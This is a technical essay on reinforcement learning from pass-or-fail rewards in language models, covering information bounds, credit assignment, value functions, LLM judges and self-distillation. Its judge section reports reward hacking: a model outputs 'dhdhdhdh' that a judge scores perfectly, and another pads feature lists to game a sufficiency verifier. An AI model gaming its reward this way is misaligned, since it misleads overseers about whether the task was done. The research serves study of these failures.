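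In Karpathy's example the success rate is 3%, so each score carries at most 0.19 bits and all hundred carry at most 19. The limit is actually lower, because the problem has one right answer and the scores show only which of the model's answers, if any, matches the stored one. The three right attempts share an answer, which leaves at most 98 different answers and 99 possible results, including no match, and $\log_2 99$ is 6.6 bits. If each attempt ran to 10,000 tokens, the model would have written a million tokens to get less than seven bits. The limit is looser for programming tasks, because many different programs can pass the same tests and each score can therefore add information.

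### Ord's comparison with pretraining

In pretraining the model can learn something from every token, and Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates how much. Identifying one token among 50,000 or 100,000 equally likely ones takes about 16 bits, so a model can gain at most that much per token at the very beginning. Once it has learned how common each token is, this limit falls to about 11 bits. As it gets better at using the preceding text, the next token becomes fairly predictable and carries about 3 bits by Ord's estimate, which he takes as typical of most of pretraining.

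For reinforcement learning, the number of bits per token depends on the length of an attempt. Companies rarely publish attempt lengths, so Ord uses DeepSeek's models. The first version of R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and the May 2025 version wrote about 23,000. An attempt of more than 10,000 tokens that ends in one pass-or-fail score yields less than 0.0001 bits per token.

For agents that carry out long tasks, Ord relies on tests of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that the model wrote about a million of those tokens, so the reward provides less than one bit of information per million tokens the model writes.

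Dividing 3 bits by these figures gives a 30,000-fold gap for reasoning problems and a 3-million-fold gap for long agent tasks. Ord's headline range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 is a little more cautious. He expects the gap to widen as companies train on longer tasks, and he cites Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, as saying that a model learning from month-long projects would gain only one bit a month.

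The pretraining side of this comparison is less certain than the reward side. Ord checks his 3 bits against the size of GPT-4. A trillion weights stored at 32 bits each take up about 30 trillion bits. He puts the training text at about 10 trillion tokens, which makes 3 bits per token. But this measures the model's capacity, not how much it has learned. In his conversation with Karpathy, Patel did a similar calculation for a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and got 0.07 bits per token.

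*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, cites earlier work in which neural networks stored about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, Ord's figure for GPT-4 would be about 0.2 bits per token. With Patel's lower number, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 700 for reasoning problems and 70,000 for long agent tasks. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 40, but on any of these estimates pretraining gives the model far more information for the same amount of computing.

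Ord notes that his figures are only upper limits, and that a reward giving partial credit could carry more than one bit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in principle carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. He also points out that bits differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board matters to almost nothing. He concludes that his argument may be much weaker than it first appears, although he still expects a gap of this size to have practical effects.

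### Long attempts and unlikely successes

Ord's calculation mostly concerns the length of an attempt. The success rate is a separate source of inefficiency, and the two multiply:

$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{FLOP}}=\frac{\text{attempts}}{\text{FLOP}}\times\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{attempt}}$$

A pass-or-fail reward gives a model less information per token when attempts are longer or when the success rate is further from one half. Ord assumes the maximum of one bit per attempt, which requires a success rate of one half. If a model instead solves a 10,000-token task once in a hundred attempts, it gains about 0.000008 bits per token, about a twelfth of what Ord's assumption would give.

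Pretraining greatly increases the information each reward can carry. If an untrained model had to learn to predict the next token from reward alone, with 100,000 tokens to choose from, its guesses would be right about once in 100,000 times, and each score would carry about 0.00018 bits. Showing the model the right token would carry 16.6 bits, roughly 90,000 times as much. DeepSeek-V3-Base already solved 15.6% of AIME problems before its reinforcement learning began, a success rate that allows up to 0.62 bits per attempt. The critics' own arithmetic therefore supports the defenders' claim that the prior is a practical necessity. AlphaZero had no human prior, but its scores stayed informative because it played against itself, and a player who faces an equal wins about as often as it loses.

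One common reply to Karpathy is that a reward confirming a rare success carries more information than one confirming a common success. A model that solves a task once in a thousand attempts does get about ten bits from the attempt that works, and GRPO responds more strongly to rare successes. But the model needs about a thousand attempts to find that success, and the average in the table already includes those ten bits. When a teacher shows the model a worked solution, the model doesn't have to search for it. If it would have reached that solution once in a million attempts, it gets about 20 bits immediately.

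On average, seeing the right answer carries at least as much information as a pass-or-fail score, because anyone who has the answer can work out the score. If a model gives three possible tokens accurate probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, seeing the right token carries 1.49 bits on average. Guessing a token according to those probabilities and learning only whether it was right carries 0.91. The reward can look more informative at high success rates because seeing a right token that the model gave 90% carries only 0.15 bits, whereas $H(0.9)$ is 0.47. But the first number covers only the cases in which the likely token was right, and the second is an average over right and wrong guesses.

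### Why a huge gradient carries one bit

One objection to all this is that the update itself is enormous. A single score changes billions of weights, each by a different amount, so it might seem that the model must be absorbing more than one bit. Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines prove that it is not. For one attempt with text $\tau$, the update is

$$G=S\cdot\text{Adv},\qquad S=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)$$

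where $S$ is the direction that makes this text more probable and $\text{Adv}$ is the advantage. Let $R$ be the reward rule, which determines what the verifier will accept and which the model does not know. Then

$$I(G;R\mid\text{history})\le I(S,\text{Adv};R\mid\text{history})=I(\text{Adv};R\mid S,\text{history})\le H(\text{Adv})$$

Here $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ is the number of bits that $X$ gives about $Y$ to someone who already knows $Z$, and the history is everything that has happened in training so far. The first step holds because $G$ is computed from $S$ and $\text{Adv}$, and a calculation cannot add information about $R$ beyond what its inputs contain. The second step holds because the model wrote the text using its current weights and some random choices. Neither depends on what the verifier will accept, except through the history, so $S$ alone provides no new information about $R$. The remaining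 information comes from the advantage and cannot exceed the advantage's entropy, which is at most one bit for a pass-or-fail score measured against a fixed baseline.

If a model makes eight attempts at a question, the software could calculate the update direction for each attempt before the verifier runs. Eight pass-or-fail scores can combine in 256 ways, but in at most nine if the question has a single right answer. In that case, the verifier selects one of at most nine updates that the software could have prepared in advance. Each update may change 671 billion weights, but the choice among them carries at most 3.2 bits of information.

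*STRIDE* (2026), a paper on giving models written feedback on their reasoning steps, also points out that a vast number of different failed attempts receive the same zero. A solution with a slip in its last line gets the same score as one based on a misreading of the question, so the score does not indicate where the mistake was or what kind it was.

The proof depends on its second step, which holds for a self-contained problem, where the model writes every token of the attempt. If the model runs a program or opens a web page, the attempt also contains text that the model did not write and could not have predicted. That text can reveal something about the task before the attempt is scored. The one-bit bound does not settle whether this kind of training teaches the model anything from such text.

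Counting bits is also slightly odd in mathematics, because the answer follows from the question. A perfect reasoner would know its score in advance and learn nothing from it, so the score carries information only for a reasoner who cannot reliably work out the answer. This fits Sutton's remark that mathematics is a matter of computation. The bound therefore limits how much information a verifier can give a model, but not how much the model could improve by working through what it already knows. The policy gradient, though, cannot produce that second kind of improvement without a reward.

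### A few hundred kilobytes of feedback

If a pass-or-fail reward carries so little information, the results in the DeepSeek paper need explaining. Thinking Machines counts 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training. At one bit per attempt, the pass-or-fail reward supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes. The separate reward for format could have added a little more until the model learned the format.

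For questions with a single right answer, the true limit is lower still. R1-Zero's 16 attempts at such a question can reveal at most $\log_2 17$, or 4.1 bits, and no number of attempts can reveal more than the answer key contains. If all 26,000 of DeepSeek's mathematics questions had three-digit answers, the key would hold about 260,000 bits, or 32 kilobytes. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens supplied up to 44 trillion bits, at Ord's 3 bits per token. Yet the model's AIME accuracy rose fivefold during reinforcement learning.

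The arithmetic and the result are compatible, because a limit on the information in a reward does not limit how much the model can improve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves this for a simple case. Picking one of $N$ finished training runs by its score can add at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so a researcher who keeps the best of eight runs adds at most three. But if one of two candidates is perfect and the other is poor, a single bit is enough to choose the perfect one. How much a bit achieves depends on the options it chooses between, which for a language model come from pretraining.

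If reinforcement learning delivers few bits, a model should be able to store what it learned in a small number of weights. Schulman and colleagues tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of numbers that adjust them. The rank sets how many numbers there are, and at rank 1, the lowest setting, an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million. They trained this model with a policy gradient on about 10,000 MATH problems with 32 attempts at each, which allows at most 320,000 bits. Rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion weights, within experimental noise.

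The smaller experiment used Llama because the pretraining data for Alibaba's recent Qwen models is known to improve their mathematics, which would have made it harder to see what reinforcement learning taught. The larger experiment, with an 8-billion-weight Qwen model and harder problems, also gave nearly identical learning curves at every rank. The models with few trainable numbers learned to backtrack and check their work, as did the model whose weights were all trained.

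The comparison with supervised learning makes this more convincing. When Schulman and colleagues trained models to imitate large sets of example answers, the low-rank (LoRA) versions kept up with full fine-tuning at first, then fell behind once they had run out of capacity, at a point that depended on their rank. They did not fall behind in the reinforcement learning experiments, as one would expect if there was much less to store. Schulman and colleagues predicted that LoRA could reproduce R1-Zero's results too.

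### Learning in 26 bytes

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fixed a set of random directions in which the weights could move and trained only how far to move along each. With 13 trained numbers (26 bytes), reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. With 120 numbers, the model reached 95%. When trained on worked solutions instead, it reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. This supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

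The 15-point gain probably overstates the effect of training the 13 numbers. Elsewhere, the same paper lists a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the untrained model, taken from another team's evaluation, so some of the low starting score may reflect how the test was set up. The harder tests are better evidence. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the untrained model averaged 40.3%, and training all 7.6 billion weights raised this to 55.2%. Training 13 numbers raised it to 50.1%, and training 196 raised it to 53.2%, which is 87% of the full improvement.

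Morris and colleagues suggest why reinforcement learning needs so little room. A worked solution contains many bits, but nothing marks which of them matter, so the model has to store the useful structure along with the author's incidental choices of wording. In reinforcement learning, the attempts contain useful signal only when combined with their scores. Features that help tend to appear in successful attempts, and irrelevant features cancel out over many attempts. The model receives less information, but nearly all of it concerns the task. They present this as a hypothesis, and their experiment fits it but doesn't rule out other explanations, such as the worked solutions not being in the model's own style.

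The best answer to Ord's comparison is that comparing total bits treats information from pretraining and information from the reward as interchangeable. Pretraining supplies many bits about what people write, and only some of them help a model solve problems. The reward supplies very few bits, but each one concerns whether the model solved the problem.

But the same explanation implies a limit on what the reward can do. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the knowledge needed for GSM8K and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Consistent with this, larger models needed smaller updates to get close to their best performance, and Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models, perhaps because they had seen similar problems in pretraining. A few bits can direct a model towards something it is already close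 to doing, but could not teach it a language from nothing. How much of this counts as new ability is still in dispute, and Morris and colleagues say their results call into question what a model learns from verifiable rewards.

Those tests covered only mathematics, but Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also found something similar in programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model by reinforcement learning, then had a second copy with very few trainable parameters learn from the first. The second copy kept 84% to 97% of the first one's accuracy, and its update was on average 14,796 times more compressible.

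A small update also leaves little room for memorising, and Zhu and colleagues use this to calculate a minimum accuracy on new questions. The gap between a model's accuracy on its training questions and on new ones depends on how many bits it takes to write down the update and on how many training questions there were. They had about 450,000 questions in each domain except database queries, where they had 2.5 million. Their formula subtracts 7 to 8 percentage points for this gap in the three smaller domains, which corresponds to an update of several thousand bits. An update of that size cannot hold the answers to 450,000 questions, so most of its success must carry over to new ones. The guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above that of the untrained model. However, the guarantee covers only new questions from the same source as the training questions, and Sutskever's complaint is about performance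 elsewhere.

### Narrow gains

Ord explains the success of reinforcement learning by arguing that the shortage of information affects breadth and not depth. DeepMind's early agents quickly became far better than people at individual games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another, and an agent that played Go at a superhuman level could not play noughts and crosses. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that developers never had in mind, so in the years of GPT-3 and GPT-4 a better score on one test usually came with improvements in areas nobody had tested. The recent successes have been in mathematics and software, the areas that companies chose for the extra training. Ord expects fewer unexpected improvements, and expects progress on targeted benchmarks to mean less than it once did.

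This is a hypothesis, as he says, and the games are weak evidence for it. Those agents started with no knowledge, whereas a language model that learns to check its work in mathematics already uses one set of weights for every subject. It is also possible that pretraining only seems to generalise unusually far because its text covers so much. In that case companies could make reinforcement learning broader by adding more kinds of task, provided they can check the results.

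### Widening the straw

Schulman and colleagues attribute the limit of one bit per attempt to using a policy gradient with a single reward at the end, not to reinforcement learning in general. If a verifier could reliably mark each of a thousand steps right or wrong, an attempt could carry up to a thousand bits, which is why process rewards are attractive. An agent that learns to predict what it will observe could also gain far more information from each attempt than its score provides.

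Zhu and colleagues saw some benefit from richer feedback. They trained a small copy on a signal from the first model at every token, and it earned 10% higher rewards on mathematics than one trained directly on pass-or-fail scores for the same number of steps. But the first model had itself learned from pass-or-fail scores, so its signal passed on what it had already learned and added no new information about which answers were right.

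In his interview with Karpathy, Patel gave the example of a woman who starts a business and finds out after ten years whether it has succeeded. Everyone would agree that she has gained a great deal of experience, and hardly any of it comes from that final result. The calculations above support this part of the critique by showing that a pass-or-fail score can carry only a tiny share of what an agent might learn from a long attempt. The method works as well as it does because pretraining has left the model so little still to learn.

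## Working out which steps earned the reward

Karpathy also complained to Patel that every token in a successful attempt gets the same credit, as if even the wrong turns were correct. This credit assignment problem is much older than language models, and researchers have several remedies for it.

### What averaging removes

Karpathy's description is accurate for a single attempt, but training uses many attempts. In the earlier group of eight, the two correct attempts get +1.73 each and the six wrong ones get −0.58 each. Suppose half of all attempts, right or wrong, include a detour that has no effect on the result. In one group, the detour might appear in both correct attempts and two of the wrong ones. Its total credit is 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 = +2.3, so the update makes the detour more likely. In the next group, it might appear in four wrong attempts and neither of the correct ones, for a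 total of −2.3. Over many groups, these credits average to zero because the detour is equally common in correct and wrong attempts.

Now suppose that half of all attempts begin with a clever substitution, which raises the chance of success from 10% to 40%. It will appear in 80% of correct attempts and 40% of wrong ones, so its average credit in such a group is 2 × 0.8 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.4 × 0.58, or about +1.4. In any one group, the useless detour typically gets a random credit of about the same size, positive or negative. After 100 groups, the substitution's total credit is about 140, while the detour's is typically about 14 in either direction, because random credits partly cancel and their total grows only with the square root of the number of groups. By then the model has made 800 attempts, or 8 million tokens at 10,000 tokens each. Halving the remaining noise relative to the signal would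 take four times as many attempts.

So the method does reinforce the steps that help, but slowly, and in practice a lot of useless text survives. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) prints a chemistry answer from an 8-billion-weight Qwen model after 50 steps of GRPO. The model wrote 5,549 tokens, used "Wait" 25 times, repeated one calculation four times, wrote that it was going in circles, and picked the wrong option. This is only one answer, but when the same model was trained with the paper's own method, described below, it was more accurate than with GRPO and its answers were on average less than a third as long. The paper's version of GRPO left out the step that favours long wrong answers, so that bias doesn't explain the difference.

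Averaging cannot remove a bad step that tends to produce right answers. If a model guesses a general rule from three small cases, and such guesses are usually correct, then guessing raises the reward and training will strengthen it. *ContextRL*, a 2026 paper on models that handle images, shows a model answering a multiple-choice physics question about two pairs of magnets. The model describes one pair as attracting each other when the picture shows them repelling, but still chooses the right option. A verifier that checks only the option gives this attempt full marks.

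*FAPO* (2025) estimated that 20% to 40% of current models' correct attempts reached the answer through flawed reasoning. During training, accuracy rose but this share stayed at about 30%. At that rate, if a model's accuracy doubled from 40% to 80%, attempts that were right for the wrong reasons would also double, from 12% to 24% of all attempts. *FAPO* nevertheless treats these attempts as useful, because a model may reach right answers by poor reasoning before it can produce a fully correct solution. Penalising them all from the start could therefore remove some of the early successes on which training depends.

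### Value functions

Sutton's answer to the problem is the value function. When Patel asked how an agent could learn from a reward that comes once in ten years, such as the sale of a start-up, Sutton replied that researchers already know how to do this. A founder who makes progress becomes more confident of reaching the long-term goal, and that rise in confidence rewards the steps that led to it. The method is called temporal-difference learning. For an agent that moves from situation $s_t$ to situation $s_{t+1}$, the usual update is

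$$\delta_t=r_{t+1}+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad V(s_t)\leftarrow V(s_t)+\alpha\,\delta_t$$

$V(s)$ is the estimate of how well things will end from situation $s$, and $r_{t+1}$ is any reward received on that step. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the estimate changes. The temporal-difference error, $\delta_t$, measures how much better or worse things look after the step than before it.

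Suppose Sutton's chess player puts her chance of winning at 0.50, captures a piece, and now puts it at 0.60. Then $\delta_t$ is +0.10, which reinforces the capture and raises the value of the earlier position. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, that value rises from 0.50 to 0.51. Over many games, these updates spread information about how games end back to earlier and earlier positions. Sutton's historical example was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro that learned by this method and, by Sutton's account, beat the world's best players.

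The same calculation would change how a model learns from a mathematics problem. The table shows an invented attempt at a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time, assuming a perfect value function and $\gamma = 1$. The last column gives the reward minus the baseline of 0.25, which is the credit GRPO would assign before dividing by the standard deviation.

| Step | Estimate after the step | Credit from the value function | Credit from the final result alone |
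|---|---|---|---|
| Starts on an approach that cannot work | 0.10 | −0.15 | +0.75 |
| Notices and abandons it | 0.25 | +0.15 | +0.75 |
| Finds the right substitution | 0.80 | +0.55 | +0.75 |
| Finishes with the correct answer | 1 | +0.20 | +0.75 |

The value function's credits add up to 0.75, the difference between the result and the starting estimate. They always add up to this difference, however accurate the estimates in between are, so the value function divides the credit among the steps, whereas GRPO gives each step the full amount. The wrong approach now gets a penalty even though the attempt succeeded, which is what Karpathy wanted.

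In November 2025 Sutskever argued to Patel for using value functions in reasoning models. If a model spends a thousand steps on a line of thought and concludes that it is unpromising, he said, a value function could immediately penalise the decision to start on it. He thinks people learn this way. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without a teacher scoring each manoeuvre, because she can already tell how badly she is driving. Sutskever also described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and, though still articulate, took hours to choose his socks. He suspects that emotions are part of a value function that evolution gave humans.

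These examples suggest that a good value function is useful, but not that a language model can learn one. Patel objected that there are so many possible partial solutions that a model may be unable to learn what each is worth, a point he attributed to the DeepSeek-R1 paper. A programmer can also have a wrong idea and then go back and change it, so a bad position does not reliably lead to a bad result. Sutskever said the objection showed a "lack of faith in deep learning" and that he expected companies to use value functions in the future, if they weren't already doing so.

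The evidence so far partly supports the objection. *VinePPO* (2024) examined the second model that PPO trains as a value function. On mathematics problems, its estimates were often imprecise and failed to separate promising steps from unproductive ones, which may explain why simpler methods such as GRPO do about as well. The paper replaced this second model by having the language model resume its solution several times from an intermediate point and taking the share of continuations that succeeded as the value of that point. This method beat PPO on several sets of mathematics problems. It was also more accurate on new problems for the same accuracy on training problems.

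The improvement shows that better credit assignment helps. But this method needs more attempts, which a value function is supposed to reduce. If a solution has 20 steps and the software tries nine continuations from each, it needs 180 continuations per attempt. Nine continuations also give only a rough estimate. If the true value is 0.5, the typical error is about 0.17, which is larger than the effect of many individual steps. The method also depends on returning to an earlier point and continuing from there several times, which is easy with text but impossible with something like running a start-up.

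Researchers are still trying to train value functions that need no extra attempts. *TPPO* (2026) describes a design in which each token adds to or subtracts from a running estimate of success, and it lists other recent work that changes how the value model learns. It also cites a method that treats the whole response as one action because credit for individual tokens was too unstable. If Sutskever is right that a value function only saves time, this part of Karpathy's complaint is about efficiency.

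### Judges that score the reasoning

Another remedy is the process reward, which the model gets for good intermediate steps. When Patel asked why this had not replaced rewards for the final result, Karpathy said that checking an answer against a stored one is easy, but there is no obvious automatic way to score a partial solution. Many companies use another language model as a judge, showing it the partial solution and the right answer and asking how well the attempt is going.

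Karpathy objects that models learn to game the judge. A judge has billions of weights, and training against it amounts to a search for text that it scores wrongly. He thinks the method might work for ten or twenty training steps but not for a hundred or a thousand. In one run he described, the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score, as if the model had solved all of mathematics. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge scored at 100%. The trainers can retrain the judge with that string as an example of a bad answer, but the new judge has new weaknesses. Karpathy supposed that these would become harder to find after a few rounds, though he was not sure.

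A value function and a judge can both score an unfinished solution, and Patel suggested to Sutskever that some people would call a judge a value function. They differ in whether their errors cancel out. If a value function scores a solution too high at one step, a later drop in its score cancels the error, because the credits must add up to the verifier's result. A judge's scores are usually added to the reward without this correction, so a model can earn reward for steps that don't help solve the problem.

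The same thing can happen without a judge. Verma used rewards that added points for good behaviour to points for a correct answer. In one run the reward stayed at 0.50 while accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. He says that changing the weights of the components only moves the loophole, since a model can always earn some combination of behaviour points without a correct answer, and concludes that the form of the reward has to change.

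One such change is to let the judge rank only the attempts that the verifier has passed. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests this on a 7-billion-weight mathematics model. The model generated up to 16 attempts at each question, and the judge helped choose four for the update. As the number of attempts to choose from rose, test accuracy first improved and then declined, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking. The decline began later when the judge ranked only correct attempts, but it still occurred. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025), other researchers tried a judge that gave partial marks for early steps, but dropped it after finding that a plain reward for the final answer worked better.

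Judges have improved since then. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a judge asked for a mark out of five often gives the same mark to two quite different attempts. Its method instead uses a 20-point scale and averages the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. It also repeats the judgement and splits it into separate questions, such as whether the attempt meets the task's requirements and whether its logs are free of errors. In one programming example, an ordinary judge gave a correct attempt and a faulty one the same mark in 88 of 100 comparisons, while the new method ranked the correct one higher in 77 of 100. On a wider set of programming tasks, the new method picked the better of two attempts about 78% of the time.

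Kwok and colleagues then added these scores to the usual rewards for correctness and format and trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on MATH with GRPO. The model reached the same accuracy in about 10% fewer steps than without the scores. The scores helped when every attempt in a group was wrong, because they still distinguished better attempts from worse ones. But the judge in this experiment scored each answer as a whole, so every token in an attempt got the same credit. The experiment therefore does not address Karpathy's point about wrong turns.

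The robot experiment gave credit for individual steps. The judge estimated from images how far the robot had got at each point in an attempt, and the training software added these estimates to the reward. With them, the robot needed about 1.8 times fewer steps to reach a given success rate, and its final success rate was 76% instead of 69%. The gain was larger than in the other experiment, which fits the idea that credit for individual steps helps more than a better score at the end, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

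There is also some doubt about what such progress scores measure. Kwok and colleagues checked whether the judge's score rose from step to step in 500 pairs of successful and failed programming attempts. The rank correlation between score and step order was 0.85 in successful attempts and 0.77 in failed ones. Rank correlation ignores the size of each rise, and Kwok and colleagues describe the scores of failing attempts as largely flat. Even so, a score that rises slightly during a failure partly rewards a model for taking more steps.

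### Which errors do harm

Karpathy's "dhdhdhdh" shows that a judge can fail badly, but not how often judges fail or which mistakes matter. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can compute the right reward for the reasoning itself. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool requested and the agent's level of authorisation. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so the program can work out exactly which features each decision depended on. The model has to explain a decision by naming those features. Its true score falls if it leaves out a feature that mattered or names one that didn't.

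The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each of several flawed verifiers, while the exact verifier also scored every attempt. The model's true score started at 0.731. The table gives its score at the end of the first run with some of these verifiers.

| Verifier used in training | Its flaw | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838 |
| Language model judge | Slightly too strict | 0.865 |
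| Outdated rules | One rule missing | 0.875 |
| Random errors, 5% per feature | Misreads some of the named features | 0.821 |
| Random errors, 15% per feature | Misreads many more | 0.678 |
| Decision only | Ignores the explanation | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | No penalty for irrelevant features | 0.667 |

The sufficiency verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. The model learned to list about eight features when only three mattered, which made the list sufficient almost automatically. The verifier gave a score of 0.94 while the true score fell. The outdated rules gave many wrong scores but did no measurable harm, because they still tended to rank better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO-style training uses only comparisons within a group. A second run with the exact verifier ended at 0.905, so chance affects these figures enough that the judge's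 lead over the exact verifier in the table means little.

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that the dangerous errors are optimistic ones, which overrate bad behaviour the model can produce, as happened with "Dhdhdhdh". They recommend checking, before training starts, how often a verifier prefers the worse of two examples of known quality. The decision-only verifier, an ordinary pass-or-fail reward, did no better than chance on this test. In training, the model nearly always got the decision right, so in 137 of the 150 steps its rewards were all equal and it learned nothing. Its explanations got slightly worse. This result supports Karpathy, but the task was too easy for a pass-or-fail reward to teach much, and harder problems would have given the model more to learn from.

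The experiment only partly addresses Karpathy's warning about judges. Its judge had the narrow job of identifying the features that an explanation named, and the researchers tested it in a single run, using no model larger than 4 billion weights. When they repeated the work with other software and models, the sufficiency verifier still did harm, but the loss was 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and they could not explain the difference. In one repeat, a weak model exploited the verifier's flaw only after more preparatory training. More capable models may therefore find more of a judge's weaknesses, as Karpathy would expect.

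### Learning from error messages

A program that crashes usually produces an error message giving the line and the cause. Pass-or-fail training discards the message and uses only the fact that the program failed. Hübotter and colleagues use the message to judge which tokens contributed to the failure.

Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), begins with an ordinary attempt. The software then puts the error message into the model's input and recalculates how probable the model would have made each token of the same attempt, had it known about the error. The credit for token $t$ of attempt $i$ is

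$$A_{i,t}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,f_i,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}$$

where $f_i$ is the feedback and the other symbols are as before. If the model gave a token a probability of 0.6 at first and 0.06 after seeing the message, the credit is $\log 0.1$, or −2.3. Tokens that the message does not affect get a credit of about zero. The software does the same for the likeliest alternatives at each position, so the model also learns what to write instead. In one example the model had to list the numbers up to *n*, and wrote code that included *n* itself. After the feedback "Don't include n", the change in probability was concentrated on the end of the range, where the mistake was. The model never saw a correct solution.

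On-policy distillation gets this kind of detailed credit from a stronger model. Hübotter and colleagues instead use the same model as both student and teacher, and the teacher's only advantage is that it is given the feedback. The new information therefore comes from the environment, which matters for Sutton's standard, though the model determines which tokens were at fault. This adds little computation, because the software reprocesses an existing attempt instead of generating another.

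The researchers tested SDPO with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 131 competitive programming problems, of which it solved 27.9% before training. GRPO raised this to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%, and SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. The model practised with half of the tests for each problem, and the researchers scored it on all of them. The scores therefore show how fast it learned to solve these problems, and are weaker evidence of how well it would solve new ones.

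The other experiment used separate test questions in science and in the use of software tools, where the verifier returned only a pass or a fail. SDPO gave the model one of its own successful attempts as feedback on a failed one, so that it could see where the two differed. SDPO averaged 70.2%, against 66.6% for GRPO. In chemistry, one model reached 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO, but in biology GRPO was about three points ahead. The verifier gave SDPO no more information than GRPO receives, so the gain must come from using the same scores better.

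Better placement of credit explains only part of the gain in programming. Hübotter and colleagues also tested a version of SDPO that averaged the credits over each attempt, so that every token in it got the same credit, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, so the error messages helped even when they weren't used to locate the mistake. Using them to locate it helped further. The gain also depended on the kind of feedback. After 60 steps, a model given only the error messages scored 39.9%, one given only its own correct solutions scored 42.6%, and one given both scored 48.3%.

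Feedback can also be a written critique, which often lets a model correct a wrong answer. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains the model to produce the improved answer on the first attempt, without a critique. SDPO rescores the original attempt, whereas this method learns from the revised one, so the model has to write a second answer.

### Whether this is a review

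Karpathy said that nothing in current language models matched the review a person makes after solving a problem, although he had noticed papers that tried. SDPO does reasonably well at the first part of such a review, judging what went well and what went badly. The model rereads its attempt knowing the result, and the training software penalises some tokens and not others. SDPO works on failed attempts as well as successful ones.

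SDPO does less well at the second part, deciding what to do next time. A programmer whose code crashes because it divided by zero may decide to check every divisor from then on. SDPO changes the probability of particular tokens in a particular program, and this helps with other programs only if the change in weights happens to generalise. Sutton's remark that nothing in gradient descent favours good generalisation applies to SDPO as much as to GRPO.

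The quality of the review also depends on the model doing it. SDPO was far better than GRPO on larger Qwen models, only slightly better on small ones, and worse on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Hübotter and colleagues say GRPO's credits are noisy but correct on average, while SDPO's are less noisy but biased by the model's own assessment of its mistakes. Since the method improved with model size, the leading companies' much larger models might benefit more, but the researchers tested nothing above 8 billion weights. Karpathy wanted to see such ideas work at the scale of a leading laboratory, and added that the laboratories are too secretive for outsiders to know whether they already work there.

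He also worried that a model's reflections are too much alike. Asked ten times to think about the same book chapter, he said, a model will write nearly the same thing each time, and a model that trains on too much of its own output gets worse. One SDPO experiment fits this. When the researchers included the model's original attempt in the material it consulted for the review, its later attempts became less varied and its score fell from 48.3% to 44.5%.

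Reviews also require information, such as an error message or a successful attempt to compare with. On programming problems that the model almost never solved, SDPO found solutions with about a third as many attempts as simple repetition needed, because each failure produced a new error message. A mathematics problem with a stored answer produces no such message. If every attempt at it fails, the model also has no successful attempt for comparison, and it learns as little from SDPO as from GRPO.

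## What the model learns from what it observes

The arithmetic on pass-or-fail scores counts only the reward, but Sutton never expected agents to learn mostly from reward. In their September 2025 interview, Patel said that a new employee learns a lot about clients and how the company works, and asked whether temporal-difference learning could carry that much information. Sutton guessed that Patel was worried about how small a reward is. He said that an agent also has its sensations, and "we learn from all the data". Most of this learning goes into the transition model, the agent's predictions of what its actions will lead to. Reasoning models could learn this way too, but only if they observe something during training and the software uses those observations.

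### Surprise as a training signal

Suppose a model takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and had given the observation that follows, $s'$, a probability of $p_\theta(s'\mid s,a)$. Its surprise is $\log_2(1/p_\theta)$ bits. To train a transition model, the software adjusts the weights to reduce the average surprise:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(s'\mid s,a)\big]$$

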